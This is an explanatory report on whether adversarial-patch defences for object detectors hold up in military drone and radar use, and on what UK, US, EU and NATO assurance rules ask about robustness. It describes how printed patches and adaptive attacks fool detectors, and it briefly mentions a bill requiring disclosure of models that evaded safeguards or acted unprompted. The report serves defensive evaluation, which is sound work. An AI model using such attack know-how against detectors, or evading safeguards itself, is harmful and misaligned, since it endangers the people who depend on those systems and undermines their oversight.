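# Testing whether AI robustness techniques transfer to military systems before they enter assurance guidelines

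## What does it mean for a robustness technique to transfer to military use?

A robustness technique is a method for maintaining an AI model's performance on degraded, unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. Researchers develop and score most of these techniques on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs, usually everyday photographs or chat prompts. Armed forces use other sensors, work in worse conditions and face opponents who adapt. A technique transfers if its measured benefit persists when the data, sensor, attacker, hardware or mission changes. A defence organisation needs to know whether a technique transfers before writing it into its assurance guidelines, which are the rules for showing that a system deserves confidence.

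The defence in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a good test case. It is designed to protect object detectors (models that draw boxes around the things they recognise) from adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a detector miss whatever carries them. PAD searches each picture for regions that share little information with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest, which recompressing the picture reveals. It blacks out the regions where both signals are strong and passes the result to the detector, which needs no retraining. On 288 photographs of pedestrians, one printable patch cut the mean average precision of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, from 96.42% to 44.07%. This score reflects both missed objects and false alarms. PAD brought it back to 85.84%, and lowered the score on pictures without a patch by about a third of a percentage point.

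Suppose someone now proposes PAD for a drone's vehicle detector. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, with a fixed camera looking down on a side street and patches on the roofs of cars. It reports the average confidence, from 0 to 1, that the detector assigned to cars that were actually present. A detector usually reports an object only when its confidence is above 0.50. After extra training on 780 pictures of the street, the detector without PAD scored 0.96 on unmarked cars. A patch made against an earlier version of the model lowered the score to 0.36 without PAD and 0.48 with it. With a patch optimised against the retrained detector itself, the score was 0.14 with no defence and between 0.14 and 0.30 with each existing defence reported. In one sample picture, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had blacked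 out. PAD therefore helped a little from above, but average confidence in the patched cars stayed below the usual 0.50 threshold.

### The working vocabulary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The car with the patterned roof is one, but the same car under snow is not, even if the detector misses it just as often.

How much a defence has to withstand depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives a clear example, in which the attacker wants the detector to miss a vehicle, knows the detector's architecture and parameters, and can print patterns to lay on or around the vehicle. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat.

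Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right when nobody interferes with them. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a particular attack, so the figure can't be interpreted unless the attack is named. If a detector finds 95 of 100 trucks, but only 40 of the same 100 when they carry a certain patch, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy against that patch is 40%.

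Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, and it can happen without an adversary. For example, a detector trained on summer streets may be flown over a snowfield. Engineers try to limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend a system to work, such as in daylight, below 100 metres and over paved roads. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, warns that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside its ODD or guaranteed to be free of errors inside it.

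All of this ends up in an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from within the US Department of Defense, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The claim might be that a detector finds nine vehicles in ten within its ODD, patched or not. Test and evaluation supplies the evidence by gathering data under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. PAD's 85.84% is good evidence about pedestrians in photographs, but an assurance case for the drone would lack an argument that the result also applies to trucks seen from the air.

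### Five things that change between benchmark and use

An argument that a robustness technique transfers to military use has to cover changes in five things: the data and sensor, the attack, the deployed software and hardware, the surrounding system with its operators, and the enemy's response over time. A technique can work under one of these changes and fail under another.

PAD's results show that a defence can keep working after one change and fail after another. When Jing and colleagues changed the detector but kept the photographs and the patch, PAD still helped, raising the score of YOLOv5s from 28.47% to 84.01%. In the side-street test, the detector was YOLOv3 again, but the view and the patch were new, and little of the benefit remained. Wang and colleagues suspect that clutter such as construction sites, together with the smoothness of the patch, made the patch harder for PAD to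 detect. A change of images can also weaken the attack. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers mostly test patches against person detectors on low-resolution photographs, and the patches tend to be less effective in images taken from cars, where pedestrians are small. Military data can differ even more from everyday photographs. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along the path of a moving platform, and there is no reason to assume that PAD's two signals are meaningful in such an image. Researchers often don't test defences on a different type of data. In the related field of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, *SoK* (2025) counts 140 defences that work on a single type of data, such as images or text, and 20 that work on several.

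The attack can change while everything else stays the same. Wang and colleagues built their own defence, also called ARMOR, which trains the detector on pictures with the background blacked out and patches of random pixels stuck on the cars. Against a patch optimised with full knowledge of ARMOR, the detector's average confidence was 0.62. The researchers then varied the attack, and the best variant, which started from a random pattern, lowered that average to 0.48. This is still far above the other defences but just under the usual reporting threshold. In the same study, the "defence-aware" patch used against PAD was tuned to the detector behind PAD, not to PAD itself, so the test was easier than the label suggests. Printing changes the attack as well. Woo and Lee found that strips laid around a car worked better on screen than a sheet on its roof, but worse once printed.

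The model may also have to change to fit the hardware that runs it. YOLOv3 takes up 241 megabytes, while a small drone may carry a model closer to YOLOv11n, which takes up 5. ARMOR still worked well with the smaller detector, giving a confidence of 0.68 compared with 0.55 without it, although the patch in this test had been made for the larger one. Later updates, or compression to fit a particular chip, would be further changes of the same kind.

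A detector's output also goes to trackers, displays and people. Wang and colleagues trained an intermediate version of ARMOR on blacked-out backgrounds, without a final corrective phase. It resisted patches almost as well as the finished method, scoring 0.59, but produced so many false alarms that its average precision on unmarked cars fell from 1.00 to 0.64. An analyst might well stop looking at its output. Kapusta and colleagues describe an organisational version of the problem, in which security testers check the software for known vulnerabilities and a safety board checks a robot's mechanics. Both checks can pass without anyone asking what an adversarial patch would make the robot do.

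The enemy's response is the hardest of the five to reproduce. The attacks in a benchmark are fixed at publication, but an opponent who keeps losing vehicles will try another pattern, cover them with a tarpaulin, or study a captured drone. A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, can imitate some of this for a few weeks. None of the patch studies above attempts to reproduce the enemy's response.

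### Transfer as a net advantage over a baseline

"It still works in the field" is too loose a standard, because the answer depends on the comparison. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, worked out the basic measure while testing 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Take a model $f$ and the same model with a robustness technique added, $f'$. The technique's relative robustness is

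$$\tau = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the changed conditions. They set beside it a second quantity, effective robustness: how far a model's accuracy under the shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. This second measure separates real robustness from a model's merely being better all round, but on its own it can mislead. Models trained on adversarial examples beat the prediction by 6.7 percentage points on average on a test with video frames. Yet among models of one common design, ResNet-50, the same kind of training left accuracy on those frames 8.5 points lower than leaving the model alone. By one measure the technique was a success. A user would have been better off without it.

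The choice of baseline matters just as much with patches. When Wang and colleagues printed a patch and fixed it to a real car, the original detector scored 0.01 and ARMOR scored 0.75. But the original detector had never trained on pictures of that street. Ordinary retraining on local pictures, with no defence added, raised the score to 0.38, which accounts for half of the 0.74 gain.

Taori and colleagues were studying shifts in general, and their measure has no separate term for peacetime cost. Against an enemy who attacks only some of the time, it needs one. Let $G$ be the technique's gain over the baseline under attack, $L$ its loss when nobody attacks, and $p$ the share of vehicles that carry a patch. The net advantage is

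$$pG - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds $L/(G+L)$. A technique transfers, in the sense used from here on, when this net advantage stays positive under the new conditions. The figures that Wang and colleagues report for ARMOR and for the plain retrained detector are enough to work it out.

| Conditions | Change on unmarked cars | Change on patched cars | Patched share needed to break even |
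|---|---|---|---|
| Street camera, digital patch, attacker knows the defence | −0.04 | +0.48 | 8% |
| Street camera, printed patch, attacker does not know it | −0.04 | +0.37 | 10% |
| Drone over a car park, digital patch, attacker knows the defence | −0.04 | +0.28 | 13% |
| Small detector, digital patch made for the large one | +0.02 | +0.13 | none |
| Model cars in motion, printed patch | −0.30 | +0.36 | 45% |

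The last row comes from tests on palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small space was unsafe. ARMOR still clearly outscores the plain detector under attack, 0.59 to 0.23. But ARMOR had learned to rely only on a car's appearance, which motion blur changes, and its score on moving cars without patches fell to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the plain detector. Nearly half the cars would have to carry patches before ARMOR scored higher overall.

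This arithmetic treats every loss of confidence as equally bad, but a commander may not. If missing a disguised vehicle is five times as bad as missing an unmarked one, the break-even share in the last row drops from 45% to 14%. Average confidence is also only a stand-in for the number of vehicles found, which a real evaluation ought to count. Any such comparison has to state both terms and the guess about how often the enemy attacks.

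### Adopting a defence and adopting a way of measuring

A guideline can specify a defence, such as training aerial detectors the way ARMOR does. Alternatively, it can leave the choice of defence open and specify a measurement that project teams must report, such as their detector's score against a patch optimised on the finished model. A defence that fails to transfer exposes the systems that use it, while a measurement that fails to transfer may make every defence judged by it look sound, whether or not it works.

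Wang and colleagues' results contain a small example. Under the patch optimised against it, the plain retrained detector gave cars an average confidence of 0.14, a plain failure at the usual threshold. Its average precision in the same test was 0.95, because cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture. A guideline that asked for average precision would have passed a detector that, as normally set up, reported almost no cars. (An engineer could lower the threshold, and on that one street it would probably work. What it would do over busier ground is unknown.)

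Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack used in the test. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which studies models that compare images of the same ground over time, reports that optimised attacks exposed failures that simple disturbances did not. Attacks made for one model mostly did much less harm to another. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of security, because nobody had tried the stronger methods available to an attacker without access to the model. On the whole, a method for measuring robustness probably transfers better than a defence does, because testers can rebuild the attack for each new sensor, but this holds only if the guideline requires them to.

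### The military delta

JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly, comes closest to addressing transfer in paragraph 36, which covers robotic and autonomous systems from the civil sector. Anyone who procures one for defence must identify the "military delta" in its operational design domain (ODD), the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those of its military use. They must also test the AI to understand any drop in performance from the "possibly benign, designed-for ODD". The paragraph draws particular attention to one part of the delta, the greater potential for malign action by an adversary.

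The phrase also appears earlier, in paragraph 26, where it relates directly to guidelines. Under that paragraph, programmes should adopt civil standards where they can, after checking that these apply, and consult military standards for the delta. A robustness technique recommended in a civil standard can therefore easily enter defence practice, and the applicability check is the main barrier.

Paragraph 36 is about systems, however, and applying it to a technique also requires testing the system without that technique in the new setting. ARMOR's move from the street camera to the drone shows why. Its confidence on patched cars rose from 0.62 to 0.71, so a team looking for a drop in performance would have found none. But its advantage over the plain detector shrank from 0.48 to 0.28, because the plain detector coped much better with patches in the drone's images of the car park.

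## What do defence assurance rules already ask about robustness?

Defence rules on AI mostly specify results and leave the means open. In the paragraphs of JSP 936 on reliability, security and assurance, the Ministry of Defence prescribes no defensive technique, whether a patch detector such as PAD or a training method such as ARMOR. It explains in paragraph 206 that, with so many technologies and ways of building them, it is "neither possible nor appropriate to be prescriptive" about how to handle the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software. A British project team can therefore reject a technique that doesn't transfer, but it has to find out for itself whether one does, with only partial help from the existing rules.

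### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

JSP 936 defines "robust" narrowly, as able to handle inputs outside the intended design and respond appropriately. Paragraph 73 lists it alongside "reliable", which means operating correctly within acceptable limits, and "secure", which includes protection against adversarial action. For a drone's vehicle detector designed for summer, finding trucks through ordinary summer haze is a matter of reliability, responding appropriately over a snowfield is a matter of robustness, and finding a truck with a printed patch on its roof is a matter of security. PAD addresses only the patch, so a good score for it doesn't show that the detector is reliable or robust in these senses.

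In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended practice. Teams must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs outside the design that they can reasonably expect. They must also analyse reasonable security threats, including those to the supply chain and the data, and put safeguards in place against the ones they identify. Paragraph 81 only recommends that designers minimise the attack surface (the set of points at which an opponent can interfere), but it requires all remaining known vulnerabilities to be reported to the risk owner, the person who answers for the risk.

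That duty covers only known vulnerabilities. A team that tries an old patch on its detector but never makes one against the finished model may have little to report. In the side-street test by Wang and colleagues, a patch made for an earlier version of the detector did less damage than one made for the detector itself, so testing only the older patch would have understated the problem. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from the ministry's science laboratory, says that assessors who find no negative evidence at all probably haven't looked hard enough.

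Paragraph 76 requires teams to set performance targets for the operating context and to demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. It gives no numbers, but the amount of testing required follows from standard statistics. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least nine in ten patched trucks, the detector must find all 29 trucks in a test of 29, or miss no more than two in a test of 61. To show that it finds at least 99 in 100, it must find all 299 in a test of 299. These figures assume that the test trucks are a fair sample of those the detector will encounter. That assumption fails if an enemy searches for the pattern that works best, and no number of trials with an older patch can correct for this.

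Where AI replaces people or older technology, paragraph 208 lets a team argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This is hard to argue for patches, because a human analyst would probably still recognise a truck with an odd pattern on its roof.

The testing rules address transfer more directly. Teams must test across the whole operational design domain (ODD), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and must demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside it. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones. Under paragraph 175, a team that demonstrates performance anywhere other than on the final operational system must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences, including any change of computing hardware. This applies to a defence that engineers tried on a desktop machine and then compressed for a drone. But like paragraph 36 on the military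 delta, paragraph 175 concerns the AI's performance and does not require teams to compare the system with and without the defence. Some of the supporting evidence, such as figures for how much of the ODD the tests covered, is also only recommended.

### Who approves, and on what assumption

The approval rules create a less obvious problem. Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves it. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-level body such as the Investments Approvals Committee, and moderate and minor risks stay with the organisation concerned, such as the Army. Under paragraph 88, teams rate the residual risk, which is what remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended".

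Suppose a surveillance detector sometimes mistakes civilian cars for military ones when someone tampers with the scene, and the team adds a robustness technique that works on its test images but fails in the field. The residual risk is then lower on paper, which may move the decision from a defence-wide committee to a single service. An overrated technique can thus reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed its weakness. Paragraph 209 works against this by requiring assurance to cover behaviour when adversarial action pushes a system outside its ODD, but the risk rating is still only as reliable as the evidence that the controls work.

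In its cover note of November 2024, the ministry described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry also undertook to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

### The UK's handbook and Model Arena

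The second part of JSP 936 gives guidance on carrying out the directive, but the public can't read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page of training material made with Dstl. *Principles into Practice*, a training card from the same site, gives some idea of the practical advice. It says developers should stress-test a system with degraded inputs and environmental noise, test it against attacks such as data manipulation and spoofing, and give it a fallback, such as a safe mode or a handover to human operators. Unlike a technique such as PAD, a fallback can limit the damage from an attack that nobody foresaw, but only if the system detects that something is wrong.

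In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which supports the adoption of AI across the ministry, published more detailed public guidance in its *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide for suppliers, describes the handbook's templates and its step-by-step process, which runs from the start of a project to monitoring in service. The templates include a model card, which summarises a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a system card, which records the risks and environment of the whole system around it. The process specifies what evidence each stage needs and to whom a team should escalate problems. Whittaker mentions no particular attack or defence.

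PAD's score on photographs of pedestrians would go on a model card. The system card is the natural place to address whether that score is relevant to a camera 80 metres above a car park. Model cards are partly meant to make reuse easier, so later projects could reuse a benchmark score out of context unless the card also records the sensor and the attack used in the test. JSP 936 provides a check by requiring anyone who reuses a model to first satisfy themselves that they have its assumptions, known weaknesses and ODD.

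The Defence AI Centre also runs its own tests. *Launching the AI Model Arena*, its November 2025 announcement, describes a platform on which suppliers show what their models can do on defence tasks. The platform scores up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, against requirements that include JSP 936. The centre presents the arena as a filter, with more comprehensive testing to follow before deployment. But it expects the automated approach ultimately to "deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques", which seems optimistic for robustness. A strong adaptive attack takes specialist work on each model and its defences. If the arena runs the same fixed attacks on all 100 models, it will favour those that happen to resist those attacks.

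By September 2026, the arena was in use for almost exactly the kind of system that might use a patch defence. The Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, invited suppliers to compete with object detectors for swarms of autonomous drones over land. The first stage, on a set dataset, would run from 16 September to 11 October. Suppliers who progressed would then have until 30 October to work with military users on increasingly representative data, and a third stage would follow in early 2027. Introducing more representative data in stages is a sensible way to deal with a change of data. The notice does not mention an enemy who tampers with what the drones see, although the arena's robustness and security tests may include some attacks.

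The Ministry of Defence wants to go even faster. In a June letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders committed to working with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A general test like this would help to find weak models quickly, but it would be less useful for judging whether a particular robustness technique suits a particular radar.

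### The American rules

The United States has a separate rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement, as The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains. The 2023 text also contains one of the most demanding robustness requirements in any of these documents. Tests have to show that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. This directly requires evidence on the enemy's response, which is the hardest of the five changes to reproduce. The directive does not cover tools that are not weapons, such as an analyst's image-search tool or a logistics planner. A September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) still included the directive in its list of policies.

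For AI more generally, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing into four parts. Model testing measures the model alone, on data. Systems integration testing covers the model inside the hardware and software that will run it, and human-system integration testing adds the people who use it. Operational testing covers the whole system in realistic missions. This division is useful for studying transfer because a technique's benefit can disappear in any of the four parts. PAD's results come entirely from model testing. The intermediate version of ARMOR resisted patches well but raised many false alarms, so it might do well under attack in a model test and then fail once analysts had to use it.

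The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December of that year, sets out procedures for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its own weapons do. The manual rests partly on the authority of Directive 3000.09.

A robustness technique is most likely to enter American practice further down that chain, through a guidebook. Slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explain that instructions and manuals state what is required, while guidebooks detail how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development, when engineers can still change the design. The responsible office's page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of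 Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging, and comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components. Guidebook writers in that position could easily borrow a method from academic work before anyone has tried it on military data.

### Europe and NATO

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU member states develop military capabilities together, has produced reference material on trustworthy AI in defence. In a risk analysis, it warns that adversarial attacks can compromise deep-learning systems that otherwise match or surpass people, and that this is especially dangerous in military uses. A companion annex surveys toolkits for evaluating AI. One of them, safeAI-kit from the German company IABG, has separate parts for analysing datasets, performance and robustness. The agency's 2025 work gives project teams a starting point,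 but it informs national authorities without binding them.

NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The 2021 text commits them to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI applications within well-defined use cases, throughout each application's life. According to JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024, and the UK expected to use the results in later versions of its own rules. A shared certificate would save allies from repeating each other's tests, but robustness shown in one country might not transfer to another, since one ally's evidence may come from cameras, terrain and attacks that another ally will never encounter.

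*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, is a more practical source for commanders. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent NATO policy.

| Document | What it requires on robustness | Evidence named | Defence method prescribed? | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | A suitable response to expected inputs outside the design, and guards against identified threats | Tests across and beyond the ODD, and analysis of how the test setting differs from the final one | No | The risk owner, with approval level set by residual ethical risk |
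| UK practitioner's handbook | Continuous review of risks through the system's life | Model cards, system cards and checklists | None in Whittaker's account | As in JSP 936 |
| UK Model Arena | A competitive showing on four categories, including robustness | Scores on defence tasks | No, suppliers bring their own models | Nobody yet, as fuller testing follows |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that work as expected against adaptive adversaries | Realistic developmental and operational tests | No | Senior Pentagon officials, for certain autonomous weapons |
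| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems | Results of those tests | Its stated scope is testing | Officials who decide on fielding |
| European Defence Agency annexes | Nothing binding | Results from evaluation toolkits | Nothing binding | National authorities |
| NATO principles | Testing of robustness within a defined use case | Certification standard in development in November 2024 | No | Member states, for their own systems |

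### The people to apply the rules

Because these rules leave so much to judgement, they need qualified people to apply them. In the UK, 17 organisations across defence have appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a senior leader who oversees how the organisation adopts and governs AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their first statements. All of them called for more suitably qualified and experienced staff, a need the ministry considers the most significant challenge. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves, so appointing them does not directly reduce the shortage. According to the report, the work of turning high-level policy into guidance for specific uses is also unfinished, and effort may be duplicated where an organisation lacks the maturity to be a good customer.

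*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that buyers need specialist judgement to tell whether an AI product works as intended, and that faster procurement doesn't supply it. Among other remedies, the brief proposes a market of trusted firms that provide assurance. These firms could run adaptive attacks that a small project team could not, but the ministry would still need enough expertise to tell a hard test from an easy one.

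Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, urge the government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing. JSP 936 already requires a good deal of testing, but the shortage of staff suggests that the weak point is carrying it out. Cole and Wilkinson also report that an agreement of August 2026 allows the UK to train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. This could help, because the data should be much closer to operational conditions than anything in a public benchmark.

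The American problem is better documented. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the CDAO's responsible-AI work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. A working council meant to help did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritised other work, including guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended that the department address the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter.

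These figures cover oversight posts, so they do not show how many people in the test ranges and laboratories can attack a vision model. That number may be hard to get. In an earlier review, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had sent the GAO no further information. The CDAO's job also involves some tension. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the same office as responsible for accelerating AI adoption across the department.

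Congress is considering a bill that would make suppliers provide more of the information. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of determining that they are material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

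Prompt news of a vulnerability is valuable to testers because they can add a previously untried attack to their next test. But the bill concerns commercial frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and its guidance for contractors would be voluntary. A small company that sells the Pentagon a vehicle detector for drones would probably fall below the bill's threshold, even if a printed patch could easily fool the detector.

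## How do field conditions differ from benchmarks, and do the usual remedies help?

One of the fullest public records of AI failing in the field without an enemy trying to fool it comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. The project has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets.

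### Maven outside the desert

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. Maven's training data was weighted heavily towards deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert scored 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. She said detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30% after the Russian invasion of 2022. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and could not recognise objects in snow,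 though Manson gave no separate figure for snow. Because the terrain, weather and targets all changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each change lowered them.

Local data brought the scores back up. The US military collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. It helped that the tanks were in plain view of satellites. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes staff phoning companies such as Microsoft to demand a better algorithm, and overnight retraining. The improvement still took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

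Two earlier figures for Maven differ but can both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials, while Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. For example, a detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also raises 100 false alarms has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong. The first users, special operators in Somalia, initially found the software useless and disconnected it.

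A figure for the model alone also doesn't show how well an analyst performs with its help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* describes a 2021 Army test in which AI alone had a precision of 44%, meaning that 44% of its detections were correct. People alone reached about 85%, and people who used the AI's output to decide where to look exceeded 95%, in about an hour instead of more than five. These figures come from one officer and have no sample size, but they suggest that a model with many false alarms can still be useful to someone who checks its output. This probably would not hold for a model that finds a fifth of the vehicles in a snowfield, because an analyst who checks only the model's detections will never see the rest.

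More recent results at sea are mixed. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy remains well short of what anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking. Bateman and Manson report that fitting the algorithms to many different drones also proved difficult.

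### What the field does to the input

Maven's trouble in Ukraine combined several changes that engineers can examine separately.

| Difference from a benchmark | What reaches the model | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Radar in place of photographs | Brightness depends on how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves towards the sensor | One vehicle looks like another when the angle changes |
| Infrared in place of photographs | Brightness depends on heat, which varies with sunshine, time of day and engine use | A cold, parked vehicle fades into the ground |
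| Sonar in place of photographs | Echoes bend and scatter with water temperature, depth and seabed | A rock looks like a mine |
| Distant targets | An object covers only a few pixels | The model misses it or confuses similar types |
| Snow, dust and smoke | Edges disappear, contrast falls and the background changes | The model misses objects it would otherwise find |
| Dirty, worn or updated sensors | Smears, noise or slightly different colours | Performance declines slowly, and nobody notices |
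| Compressed or faulty video links | Blocky patterns and missing strips | Small details vanish |
| Few labelled examples of enemy equipment | A clear image of something the model hardly knows | The model names a more familiar vehicle |
| Small onboard computers | Shrunken pictures or skipped frames, often with a smaller model | The model misses small or fast targets |
| Lost connections | No updates, and no analyst to check the output | The same error continues until the link returns |

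Distance is the easiest of these to put in numbers. A target of length $L$ at range $R$ covers about

$$n = \frac{fL}{pR}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens and $p$ is the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. With a 50-millimetre lens and pixels 5 micrometres apart, a tank 7 metres long covers 35 pixels at 2 kilometres and 7 pixels at 10. If the onboard computer has to halve the width of each picture, the distant tank shrinks to three or four pixels. Training can't recover a detail that the picture no longer contains.

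The harm from blur or compression depends heavily on the task. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 kinds of simulated damage, each at five levels of severity, to overhead photographs. One model, RVSA, named the type of scene correctly in 84.6% of undamaged pictures but in only 23.5% of those with motion blur. On a second task, labelling every pixel by what it showed, motion blur lowered the same model's score by less than 5 points, while compression lowered it by 22. A drone team that relied on the scene-naming results would worry about blur from vibration and might overlook compression in its video link.

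Slow changes are harder to detect. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, cites dirt on a sensor and sensor software updates as causes of distribution shift. It warns that models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside their training data. A routine camera update could therefore make the detector less accurate without triggering an alarm.

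Lost connections affect both the model and attempts to fix it by retraining. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between military hardware, which governments buy over decades, and the AI models on it, which may need changes within hours. Maven's suppliers could send out retrained algorithms because they had working links, but a drone whose link the enemy has jammed keeps its old model until it returns.

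Labelled images of enemy equipment are scarce because the enemy doesn't cooperate, and collecting and labelling images takes a lot of work even when the vehicles are available. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a radar dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types built at China's National University of Defense Technology. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 14 more spent about four months labelling them. For Maven, the Pentagon first used volunteers from the armed services as labellers, but their labels were inconsistent and they sometimes wrote expletives on the images. One US agency now has a labelling contract worth $700 million, according to The Wire China.

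### Radar scores that depend on the background

Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud, so it avoids some of the camera's problems. But its image of a vehicle consists mostly of strong echoes from corners, edges and flat plates, and a small turn changes which echoes dominate. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds that features learned from ordinary photographs may not capture these echoes well.

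For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition mainly on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles, and current networks score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, erased the central part of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of background. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers have known since the mid-2000s that MSTAR's backgrounds reveal which vehicle is in the image, but it was less clear whether newer data would solve the problem.

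A network that relies on the background can still score well when the training and test images come from the same places. On Liu and colleagues' dataset, which covers five kinds of scene, Shaya's network scored 90.8% on full images and 63.3% with the vehicle removed. Shaya then trained it on sandstone and bare soil and tested it on factories, city streets and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. With only the background visible, it fell from 75.6% to 6.9%.

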